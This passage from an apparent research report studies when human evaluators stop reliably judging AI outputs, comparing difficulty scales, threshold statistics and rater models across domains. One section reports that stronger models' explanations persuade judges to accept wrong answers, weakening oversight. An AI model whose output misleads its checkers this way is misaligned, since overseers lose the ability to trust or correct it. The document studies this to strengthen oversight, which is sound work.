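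The main advantage of measuring difficulty in expert time is that the unit is the same in every domain. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, already rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take human professionals. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For evaluators, though, the relevant time is how long an expert needs to check the output, which can be very different from how long she would need to produce it. Mertens and colleagues asked models for answers of no more than 700 words even when the task would take a person days, and an expert might read such an answer in a few minutes.

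Even checking time combines different activities, since an hour spent looking up drug interactions isn't the same as an hour spent following an argument. Using the same deadline in every domain can also make the thresholds lie close together. If raters have 20 minutes per output, they will probably start to fail in every domain when outputs take considerably longer than that to check.

Researchers can also ask a separate group of people how hard the items are. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) for additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They placed all five on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how often participants expected people to fail. Other participants then judged answers from models up to GPT-4, and the researchers plotted those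 participants' mistakes against difficulty. These plots are the nearest thing to a set of accuracy curves for human evaluators in several domains.

Participants reliably spotted wrong answers only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty. In the other three domains, they accepted too many wrong answers even at the easy end. The failure thresholds for those domains must lie below the easiest items in the study, but how far below is unknown. Xu and colleagues' data have a similar limitation, because individual accuracy was below 80% on all nine sources.

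Much of this apparent evidence for the domain-by-domain hypothesis probably comes from the scale, which measures how hard a question is to answer. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97 out of 100 because hardly anyone expects to find the word, but once a model answers "acknowledgements", a rater can confirm it by ticking off the letters. A question asking for the largest city within 27 kilometres of Toronto scores 92, and a rater who doesn't know the answer would find it almost as hard to check as to work out herself. On a scale of checking difficulty, the anagram might be among the easiest items in the study.

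Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues take another approach, which doesn't depend on how well any group performs. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a task's demands from 0 to "5 or above", and had an AI model apply them to 16,108 items from AI benchmarks. Five rubrics cover branches of knowledge, others cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and one covers volume, the difficulty that comes from putting many simple parts together.

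Separate ratings for volume and required knowledge could be very useful, because researchers could plot accuracy against volume among outputs that demand the same level of knowledge, and against knowledge among outputs of the same volume. However, the rubrics currently rate how difficult a task is to do, so someone would have to rewrite them to rate how difficult the output is to check.

The last option is to use the strength or release date of the model that wrote the output. This needs no extra measurement, and it's close to the practical question of whether people will still be able to check next year's models. But strength is hard to measure precisely. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A single figure for strength also doesn't apply to every domain. If release date is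 used instead, the date at which evaluators start to fail depends on both the difficulty they can handle and how quickly AI reaches it.

Expert checking time is probably the best main difficulty scale, with separate ratings for knowledge and volume. If the domains' thresholds lie close together on one scale and far apart on another, then whether the domains appear to fail at similar difficulty depends mostly on the choice of scale.

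### How a scale can build in the answer

Some difficulty scales make every domain appear to fail at the same point, whatever the raters do. If researchers define an output's difficulty as the share of their raters who misjudged it, accuracy is 100% minus difficulty by definition. Accuracy will then fall below 80% as difficulty passes 20% in law, medicine and every other domain, which would look like perfect threshold synchrony.

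The same circularity is harder to spot in more sophisticated analyses. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, estimates people's ability and items' difficulty together. To fix the zero point, researchers commonly set the average person's ability to zero. If they do this separately for each domain and ignore guessing, the average rater has a 50% chance of correctly judging an output of difficulty zero in every domain.

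In the earlier example of raters who differed in diligence, the average rater started to fail at difficulty 2 in law and 8 in surgery. Fitting a separate model to each domain would set both numbers to 0 and erase the six-point gap. Subtracting each domain's average difficulty can have the same effect if the researchers chose outputs whose average difficulty in each domain is near the point where raters start to fail.

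Using a separate group of raters doesn't necessarily help. If both groups are random samples of the same population, an output that 20% of one group misjudge will be misjudged by about 20% of the other in every domain, so the thresholds still coincide. The second group has to differ in a way relevant to the question. For example, researchers could measure difficulty by how often specialists with unlimited time make mistakes, then test specialists who have a deadline. The thresholds would show how much the deadline reduces accuracy in each domain, but not whether the outputs that specialists misjudge even with unlimited time are equally demanding across domains.

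### Measuring how far apart the thresholds lie

Suppose a study measures difficulty in doublings of expert checking time, so that difficulty 4 means 16 minutes and difficulty 5 means 32. Accuracy falls below 80% at difficulty 4 in one domain, 5 in a second, 6 in a third and 7 in a fourth. The natural measure of threshold synchrony is the standard deviation of these thresholds, which is 1.29 doublings. A smaller standard deviation means the domains fail at more similar difficulties.

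For this purpose the sample size is four, however many people took part. Hiring another thousand raters would locate each of the four thresholds more precisely but would reveal nothing about a fifth domain. The 95% confidence interval given earlier for four domains, 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value, is one case of a formula that holds under the same assumptions for any number of domains $K$, with a measured standard deviation $S$ and a true one $\sigma$:

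$$S\sqrt{\frac{K - 1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; S\sqrt{\frac{K - 1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ values are points on the chi-squared distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom. With 20 domains the interval narrows to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the measured value.

With only four domains, the true spread in the example could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.8 doublings. At the lower end, a typical domain fails at a checking time within a factor of 1.7 of the average, which would support the broad-wave hypothesis. At the upper end, the factor is 28, so one domain might fail on outputs that take minutes to check and another on outputs that take days. With 20 domains and the same measured spread, the range would be 1.0 to 1.9 doublings.

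Measurement error in the thresholds makes the domains look more spread out than they are. Researchers can roughly correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the thresholds. If each of the four thresholds has a standard error of one doubling, the variance falls from 1.67 to 0.67 and the standard deviation from 1.29 to 0.82. With only four domains, this correction is very uncertain.

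### From difficulty to dates

Evaluators who share a limit can still reach it years apart, as with software and the clinic. If $T_k$ is the failure threshold in domain $k$, $A_k$ is the difficulty of the AI's current output there, and difficulty rises at a rate $r$, then evaluators will fail after a time of

$$\frac{T_k - A_k}{r}$$

Suppose evaluators in every field become unreliable once AI output represents 16 hours of human work. AI currently produces work that would take a person eight hours in software and 15 minutes in some other field, and both lengths double every four months. Software evaluators will fail after one doubling, in four months. Evaluators in the other field will fail after six doublings, in two years. A record of these dates would seem to support the domain-by-domain hypothesis, even though the human limit is the same in both fields.

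Gaps of this size are realistic. METR found in 2025 that time horizons, mainly for software and research tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 6.6 doublings, or about 27 months at the faster pace and 46 at the slower one.

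Conversely, if legal evaluators fail three doublings earlier than surgeons, but AI is also three doublings further behind in law, both groups will fail at the same time for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore need to measure human thresholds and AI progress separately and then combine them. They can do this by asking today's raters to judge work from models released over several years.

### Whether AI improves evenly

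Mertens and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how evenly AI is improving. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly goes from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it gradually gets better at nearly everything. They took 6,648 tasks that were at least partly text-based from the US government's catalogue of occupations and wrote realistic examples of each. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted the examples. People with experience in the relevant occupation made 60,845 evaluations, scoring each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

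The models succeeded 60% of the time by this standard. Their success rate was only about seven percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and with a few exceptions the gains were similar across types of work. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best available models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

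If AI is advancing this evenly, the demands on evaluators may also rise together, as they must for evaluators to fail in a broad wave. Success rates still ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The best models' success rate rose by eight to ten percentage points a year, so this gap equals roughly two years of progress, much less than one would expect from METR's figures.

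"Success" here means that a person approved the answer, so evaluators' errors can distort the measured success rate. Suppose the true success rate is 70% on short tasks and 40% on long ones, and evaluators accept every good answer. They also accept 20% of the bad answers on short tasks and 50% on long tasks, where mistakes are harder to find. The measured success rate would be 76% on short tasks and 70% on long ones. The evaluators' errors would make a real drop of 30 points look like a drop of six.

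There is no direct evidence that this happened. The researchers used attention checks, replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, and think that judging only the final output is unlikely to have biased their results much. But unlike random noise, mistakes that become more common on longer tasks would flatten the curve in this way.

METR's tasks, which more often have definite answers, show a much steeper decline with task length. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues use, METR's slope is −1.08 and theirs is −0.27. They think the difference in the kind of task is the most likely explanation, and they may well be right. The gap could also arise because workers miss more errors in answers to long tasks. Someone could test this by planting errors in answers to short and long tasks and comparing the share that workers catch.

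### Whether better models make errors harder to spot

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on five benchmarks, two on mathematics and three on factual questions. Three smaller AI models judged whether each answer was correct, first seeing only the answer and then seeing it with the model's explanation.

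The table shows the results on MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct answers | Rejected, if the judge had first accepted the answer | Rejected, if the judge had first rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 47.9% | 84.4% |
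| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 | 71.2% | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 5.2% | 27.5% |

The judges rejected far fewer wrong answers from the three most accurate models. When a judge initially spotted that Grok-4 was wrong, Grok-4's explanation changed the verdict about four times in five. Part of the change may come from the procedure, which let judges reason before their first verdict but made them give the second immediately. But the procedure was the same for every model, so it doesn't easily explain the differences between them.

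A more serious problem is that better models get different questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3's mistakes are presumably on harder questions than OLMo2-7B's, and the judges might have struggled with those questions whichever model had answered them. Some of its "mistakes" may even be errors in the answer key. The mathematics results also rest on very few wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that is right 98% of the time gives only about four wrong answers to judge.

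A model's strength does not reliably predict how hard its errors are to spot. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time, compared with 33% to 49% for the three smallest models. Yet judges caught about four-fifths of its mistakes, a rate similar to that for the smallest models.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two model families through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. They conclude that the models' accuracy improved greatly while the judges' ability to tell right from wrong answers barely changed. Their detailed results are slightly more encouraging, since their balanced measure, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, rose by 5 to 13 percentage points between the first and last stages in all eight combinations of model and benchmark they list. But the gains came mostly from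 recognising correct answers. In all eight combinations, judges who had first rejected a wrong answer were persuaded by its explanation more often after post-training than before.

These judges were AI models, and there is little evidence from people. Nineteen students who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 MATH500 problems, with a few minutes for each and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With fewer than 160 judgements in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. The students agreed moderately well with the AI judges, but the study did not test whether people catch fewer errors from stronger models. It also covered only mathematics, so it can't show whether errors become harder for people to spot at the same rate in different subjects.

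Two attempts to help the AI judges suggest that judges may fail for different reasons in different subjects. In mathematics, rewriting an explanation to point out where it conflicted with the model's other attempts helped consistently. On factual questions this did not help consistently, but having a stronger model check the individual claims and mark the false ones did. If people are similar, stronger models could make errors harder to spot in both subjects, but evaluators would miss errors in mathematics because they overlook inconsistencies and on factual questions because they lack the facts.

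## Statistical models that separate raters, domains and items

A rater who gets 70% of medical items right may be a mediocre evaluator, or a good one who knows little medicine or happened to receive hard items. Her score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but a regression model with separate terms for general skill, domain knowledge and item difficulty can. The model also estimates rater correlation.

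### Building the model term by term

Let $p$ be the probability that rater $r$ correctly judges item $i$, an AI output of difficulty $x_i$ in domain $d$. The model adds up influences on the log-odds of a correct judgement because log-odds, unlike probabilities, are not limited to values between 0 and 1. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50% accuracy, 1.1 to 75% and 2.2 to 90%.

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu_d + \beta_d x_i + u_r + v_{rd} + w_i$$

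- The domain mean $\mu_d$ is how well the average rater does in domain $d$ on an average item of difficulty zero.
- The difficulty effect $\beta_d$ is how much the log-odds change with each unit of difficulty in that domain. It is normally negative.
- The general rater effect $u_r$ is how much better or worse this rater does than average in every domain.
- The rater-by-domain effect $v_{rd}$ is her additional strength or weakness in domain $d$.
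- The item effect $w_i$ covers whatever makes this item easier or harder than its difficulty rating predicts.

Suppose a surgery item has difficulty 4, with $\mu_d = 2.5$ and $\beta_d = -0.3$. The average rater's log-odds of correctly judging an average item of that difficulty are 2.5 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.3. Now suppose a particular rater is a good evaluator in general (+0.5) but weak in surgery (−0.4), and the item is slightly misleading (−0.3). Her log-odds are 1.3 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, so she has a 75% chance of judging it correctly.

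Statisticians call $u$, $v$ and $w$ random effects because the model treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. The effects are crossed, since each rater judges many items and many raters judge each item. Without the item effect, a single misleading legal item that fooled 100 raters would count as 100 separate observations that people judge law badly. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's answers, questions differed far more than people did, so the item effect matters. But their model had no rater-by-domain effect, which is needed to calculate a rater correlation.

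Failure thresholds come from the first two terms. The average rater's accuracy on an average item falls to a level $A$ at

$$x_A = \frac{\mu_d - \ln\frac{A}{1-A}}{-\beta_d}$$

For 80% accuracy, the logarithm is 1.39. In the surgery example, the threshold is (2.5 − 1.39)/0.3, or 3.7. If law had the same slope but a domain mean of 4, its threshold would be 8.7. The variances of the rater effects don't appear in this formula, so threshold synchrony and rater correlation come from different parts of the same model. The formula assumes that accuracy can fall to zero. To allow for a guessing level or a lapse rate, researchers would have to put the same terms inside the accuracy curve from the previous section.

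### From variances to a rater correlation

A rater's overall advantage in law is $u_r + v_{r,\text{law}}$, and in medicine it is $u_r + v_{r,\text{med}}$. If the three effects are independent, the two advantages have only $u_r$ in common, so their covariance is the general variance, $\sigma_u^2$. Each advantage has a variance of $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the rater correlation:

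$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

With a general variance of 0.30 and a rater-by-domain variance of 0.20, the correlation between a rater's skill in any two domains is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Where the average rater is right 75% of the time, a rater one standard deviation above average is right 86% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below is right 60% of the time. If we know only that a rater is one standard deviation above average in law, our best guess is that she is 0.6 standard deviations above average in medicine, or about 82% accurate.

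This correlation is between raters' underlying abilities, and it would be higher than the correlation between their raw scores because raw scores also contain luck. The model can separate the rater-by-domain effect from luck only if each rater judges at least two items per domain, and in practice many more.

The formula rests on several assumptions that a real study could easily violate:

- Every pair of domains has the same correlation. Contract law and evidence law are probably closer to each other than either is to surgery. With enough data, researchers can estimate a separate correlation for each pair.
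- Raters differ equally in every domain. If the rater-by-domain variance were 0.10 in law and 0.60 in surgery, the correlation would be $0.30/\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.90}$, or 0.50.
- The correlation can't be negative. If researchers pool lawyers with doctors and the true correlation is negative, the software will probably estimate the general variance as zero, which is one way to get a singular fit like the one Recchia and colleagues encountered.
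- Accuracy measures ability. As the neutral and accepting raters showed, a habit of accepting outputs can produce a high correlation, or a negative one, among people who are equally good at telling correct outputs from flawed ones.

The last problem has a neat solution, which is to model whether the rater flags the item instead of whether she is right. Let $f_i$ be ½ for a flawed item and −½ for a correct one, and let $\Phi$ be the reverse of the function $z$, so that it turns a point on the normal curve back into a proportion. Then

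$$\Pr(\text{flag}) = \Phi(d'_{rd} f_i - c_{rd})$$

where $d'_{rd}$ and $c_{rd}$ are the rater's sensitivity and criterion in that domain. Researchers can split each of these into a general part and a domain part, just as they split accuracy. This gives one rater correlation for sensitivity and another for response bias.

### Adding what raters know

Some people know more than others about nearly everything, and they would do better in every domain even if attention never mattered. The general variance includes these differences in knowledge, so it isn't a measure of attention or any other general limit. If raters take a short test of each domain before the study, researchers can add a term $\gamma k_{rd}$, where $k_{rd}$ is the rater's knowledge score in that domain. The remaining general variance then describes differences that carry over between domains among people with the same test scores.

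Those differences could come from attention, reading speed, effort or a readiness to accept what the AI wrote. They could also come from knowledge that the test missed. Suppose broad education explains all of the general variance of 0.30, and researchers measure it with a test with a reliability of 0.7. Adding the test score to the model removes 70% of that variance and leaves 0.09, which researchers might mistake for the effect of attention.

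Controlling for knowledge can also make the remaining general variance too small. Attentive people probably learn more over the years and do better on the knowledge test itself, so controlling for knowledge removes part of the effect of attention.

Researchers should report both variances as well as the correlation, because the correlation alone can mislead. If adding knowledge scores reduces the general variance from 0.30 to 0.15 and the rater-by-domain variance from 0.20 to 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.75. General differences between raters have halved, but anyone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that they had become more important.

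A limit that all raters share equally, as with the raters who all failed at 20 steps, appears in $\beta_d$, which describes how accuracy declines for the average rater. It doesn't appear in either variance.

### Who loses accuracy fastest

The model so far assumes that each additional unit of difficulty costs every rater the same log-odds. But two raters who do equally well on a one-page memo may do very differently on a forty-page one. To allow for this, researchers can replace $\beta_d$ with $\beta_d + b_r + c_{rd}$, where $b_r$ is how much more or less difficulty affects this rater in every domain and $c_{rd}$ is how much more or less it affects her in domain $d$. (This $c_{rd}$ is a slope, not the criterion.) The correlation between raters' slopes in different domains has the same form as before:

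$$\rho_{\text{slope}} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

A high value means that the people who lose accuracy fastest in law also lose it fastest in surgery. Limited attention or working memory would produce this pattern if people differ in how much they have. Knowledge gaps would mostly affect $c_{rd}$, because a lawyer's training helps her with hard legal items but helps little with surgical ones.

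When slopes vary, there is no longer a single rater correlation. Suppose $x$ counts up from the easiest items, where the variances are 0.30 and 0.20 as before, and that raters' slopes are unrelated to how well they do on those items. If the slopes have a general variance of 0.04 and a domain-specific variance of 0.01, then at difficulty 3 the rater correlation is

$$\frac{0.30 + 9 \times 0.04}{0.30 + 9 \times 0.04 + 0.20 + 9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.66}{0.95} = 0.69$$

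If the two slope variances were swapped, the correlation at difficulty 3 would be 0.41. A study that used only easy items would report 0.60 in either case. Whether the correlation rises or falls as outputs get harder is therefore more informative than its value at any one difficulty, and a study needs items with a wide range of difficulty to measure this.

### Ability alone and ability with an AI

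The closest published application of these ideas compares two conditions instead of two domains. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI model. They gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, while allowing for the difficulty of each question. In outline:

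$$\text{alone: } \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_r - d_i \qquad\qquad \text{with AI: } \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \kappa_r - d_i$$

According to Riedl and Weidmann, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. People with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained most. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone.

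Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, compare models by expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen answers. Treating the two abilities, $\theta$ and $\kappa$, as distinct improved this by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. This is good evidence that the abilities differ, though they could still be closely related, since with enough data researchers could distinguish even two abilities that correlate at 0.9.

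People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. Their gains on these questions correlated with their gains on questions it could solve (0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96). This is hard to explain if people were just copying the AI's answers. But if they had already attempted the same questions alone, some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

A test that evaluators take alone is a poor substitute for watching them work with AI output. Someone who passes a pharmacology exam may still be bad at noticing a model's errors about drugs.

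Riedl and Rosas also used these data for a first test of varying slopes, which let the effect of difficulty differ between people. They report that this did not improve predictions at all. They estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it was at least 16% as large as the main effect. One number per person was apparently enough for both easy and hard questions.

This result should not be extended to the broad-wave hypothesis, because the data probably contain no comparison between domains. The AI models and subjects match those in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a public dataset collected from online workers. Each worker there received 12 questions from a single subject (mathematics, physics or moral scenarios), so the rater-by-domain effect cannot be separated from the general rater effect. There were also few very hard questions. In pilot studies,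 Chang and colleagues found that college mathematics was too difficult for most workers, who tended to accept the AI's first answer, so they included only two college questions in each set of 12. Differences in how quickly people lose accuracy might appear only at that level.

### Several abilities at once

In the simplest model from item response theory, each person has one ability $s_r$ and each question one difficulty $d_i$, and the log-odds of a correct answer are $s_r - d_i$. Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do great minds think alike?* that this model wrongly implies that if a history question is harder than a science question for one person, it is harder for everyone, including historians.

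A model with several abilities removes this restriction. Gor and colleagues give each person a skill on each of several dimensions, and each question a difficulty and a relevance on the same dimensions:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_k r_{ik}\,(s_{rk} - d_{ik})$$

The relevances $r_{ik}$ of a question add up to 1. A question might be 80% about law and 20% about following a long argument. If a person's skill exceeds the difficulty by 2 in law and falls short by 3 in following arguments, her log-odds of answering correctly are 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so she has a 73% chance of getting it right.

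They applied this to more than 300,000 answers to quiz questions from 155 trivia players and about 70 AI systems. Five dimensions were enough, as adding more barely improved predictions. Only some of them correspond to subjects, such as science or history. Another is what the researchers call abductive recall, the ability to work out from indirect clues what a question is about. People beat GPT-4 Turbo on this dimension, while large models often beat people on historical events. The dimensions on which evaluators differ may therefore not match the domains that researchers chose in advance.

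The study can't provide a rater correlation for people, though. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined the 155 players into 20 artificial "human agents", most of which pooled several players of similar skill and used their majority answer. Pooling removes many of the individual differences that a rater correlation measures. Gor and colleagues also assumed that anyone who answered correctly after one clue would have done so after every later clue, and that anyone who answered wrongly would have been wrong after every earlier clue. These assumptions are reasonable for a quiz, but they fix in advance part of the relation between difficulty and accuracy that researchers studying evaluators would want to measure.

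Gor and colleagues fix the scale by setting the average difficulty to zero on each dimension, which can erase real differences in difficulty between dimensions, just as it can between domains. Fitting people and machines together raises another doubt, because Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which standard estimation methods were designed.

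### When the data can identify several abilities

If every long item in a study is legal and every short one is medical, nobody can tell whether a rater who fails on the legal items has trouble with length or with law. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) proves more generally that if nearly all the items that require one ability also require a second, the data can't distinguish the first from the second. But a study can separate law, medicine and attention without testing any of them alone, if some items require law and attention, others medicine and attention, and others law and medicine.

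Researchers can identify the abilities through their choice of items. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) describes how test designers deliberately write some items that don't require certain abilities, so the model can set the effects of those abilities on those items to zero. When the abilities are uncorrelated, a model with $K$ abilities needs at least $K(K-1)/2$ suitably placed zeros. With one general ability and four domain abilities, $K = 5$ and the minimum is ten.

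The bifactor model uses this idea. It has one general factor $G$, which affects every item, and a separate factor $S_d$ for each domain, which affects only the items in that domain:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i G_r + b_i S_{rd} - d_i$$

The loadings $a_i$ and $b_i$ describe how strongly each item depends on the two factors. If all the loadings are 1, the model is the crossed random-effects model again, with $G$ as the general rater effect and $S$ as the rater-by-domain effect. Letting the loadings vary is useful when some items depend mostly on attention and others mostly on knowledge.

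But every legal item in a bifactor model measures the general factor as well as the legal one, so the two can't be separated without a further assumption. Usually, the model requires the general and domain factors to be uncorrelated. The legal factor is then what remains of legal judgement after the general factor has explained all it can. This isn't the same as knowledge of law, since people who know a lot of law may also be unusually attentive.

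Each domain factor also needs enough items. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, put the minimum at three measures per factor. Some versions of the model allow domain factors to correlate. According to *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024), those correlations must not be so strong that one factor duplicates the others.

Even with enough items, the general factor can absorb a domain factor. *One p-Factor for All?* describes an attempt to fit a bifactor model to psychiatric symptoms in 1,000 people, which failed to converge because the general factor absorbed the thought disorder factor. If the same happened to the legal factor in a study of evaluators, the "general" factor might mostly reflect performance in law.

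### Why a bifactor model often fits better even when it is wrong

A bifactor model's good fit to the data is weak evidence of a general ability to evaluate. Intelligence researchers have long argued about this inference.

Researchers usually compare bifactor models with a higher-order model, in which the general factor affects scores only through domain abilities. Suppose legal ability correlates at 0.6 with the general factor, and two legal tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on legal ability. The general factor then has effects of 0.48 and 0.30 on the two tests, and the part of legal ability it doesn't explain has effects of 0.64 and 0.40. The ratio of the first effect to the second is 0.75 for both tests, and the higher-order model requires the same ratio for every legal test. A bifactor model lets the ratio differ from test to test. The higher-order model is therefore a special case of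 the bifactor model, so the bifactor model can always fit at least as well and usually fits better.

Cucina and Byle compared the bifactor and higher-order models on 58 datasets with a total of 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fitted better in more than 90% of 166 comparisons. In earlier simulations where the higher-order model was true, common fit measures still picked the bifactor model 64% to 83% of the time, but they argue that this bias is too small to explain a rate above 90%.

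This reply assumes that one of the two models is true. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, tested what happens when neither is true. They simulated 1,000 datasets from each of the two models and 1,000 from a network model, which resembles the mutualism model and has no general factor. All three simulations used values from a well-known adult intelligence test.

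When the higher-order model generated the data, measures that properly penalise extra complexity chose it nearly every time, and one of them, the BIC, chose it in all 1,000 datasets. So the earlier simulations probably went wrong because they used unsuitable measures to choose between models. But when a network generated the data, the bifactor model beat the higher-order model every time. Kan and colleagues think a network is the likelier explanation for the real results, because bifactor models fit real test scores adequately but not perfectly, as they did in the network simulations. A true model should fit almost perfectly. Defenders of the bifactor model can answer that the true bifactor model may be slightly more complicated than the versions researchers have tried.

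A study of evaluators should therefore include a network model in the comparison and treat a good bifactor fit as a convenient summary of the data. *Going “Up” to Move Forward* likewise warns against choosing a model because it fits well, and uses the S-1 bifactor model instead. This model omits the specific factor for one chosen reference domain, so the general factor represents whatever people need in that domain. For evaluators, the reference domain could be a task that requires almost no subject knowledge, such as finding discrepancies between two long lists. The general factor would then have a clear meaning before anyone looked at the results.

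### Severe and lenient graders

Many evaluators give AI outputs a grade instead of accepting or rejecting them. The graded counterpart of a readiness to flag is severity, the tendency to give low scores to everything. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, estimate it with a many-facet Rasch model. For output $n$, grading criterion $i$ and rater $j$, the log-odds of a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ are

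$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's threshold between neighbouring scores. If $\theta_n$ is 1 and the other terms are zero, the output has a 73% chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores. If the rater's severity is 1.5 instead, the same output has a 38% chance.

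Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stayed near the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike than they are. After adjustment, summaries from two AI systems trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, above the human-written ones. The new order isn't certain, because the model was fitted to each system separately, and separate fits may not share a zero point. They also tried a joint model, but the data were insufficient to identify it.

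The same problem arises when comparing domains. If lawyers grade only legal outputs and doctors only medical ones, low medical scores could mean that doctors are severe or that the outputs are bad. Some raters have to grade in both domains so that the model can put the scores on a common scale. Severity can also depend on the material, since individual raters in the summary study were harsher towards some systems than others. A model for several domains should therefore split each rater's severity into a general part and a domain-specific part.

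Adjusting for severity doesn't show whether raters are right. The model estimates quality from the ratings, so if every rater overlooks the same mistake, the output gets a high $\theta_n$. To find out whether evaluators are failing, researchers have to compare the adjusted scores with an answer key.

### Splitting accuracy into knowledge and consistency

The models above estimate how much raters differ but reveal little about what a poor rater does wrong. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, addresses this by comparing how a judge uses the available clues with how those clues relate to the truth.

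In a typical study, a judge sees many cases, each described by a set of cues, and makes a numerical judgement about each one. Researchers fit one regression that predicts the true outcome from the cues and another that predicts her judgement from the same cues. The correlation between her judgements and the outcomes, $r_a$, then splits up as follows:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

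- Predictability, $R_e$, is how well the cues predict the outcome. It limits how well anyone can do by combining the cues in a simple weighted sum.
- Consistency, $R_s$, is how well the cues predict her judgements. It is low if she treats similar cases differently.
- Knowledge, $G$, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and shows whether she gives the cues the right weights.
- The last term, with $C$, covers knowledge that the regressions miss. It is usually small, as $C$ averages about 0.08.

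If we ignore the last term, a judge with knowledge of 0.8, predictability of 0.7 and consistency of 0.8 has an accuracy of 0.45. Her accuracy drops to 0.28 if her knowledge falls to 0.5, or if she gets tired and her consistency falls to 0.5 instead. Researchers who measured only accuracy couldn't tell these cases apart. The lens model lets them distinguish a knowledge gap from wandering attention without changing the task, but only roughly, because a judge who uses a good cue that they didn't record will look inconsistent.

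*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 lens model studies, covering 49 tasks and 1,055 participants. The table gives averages corrected only for sampling error.

| Field | Accuracy | Knowledge | Consistency | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
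| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
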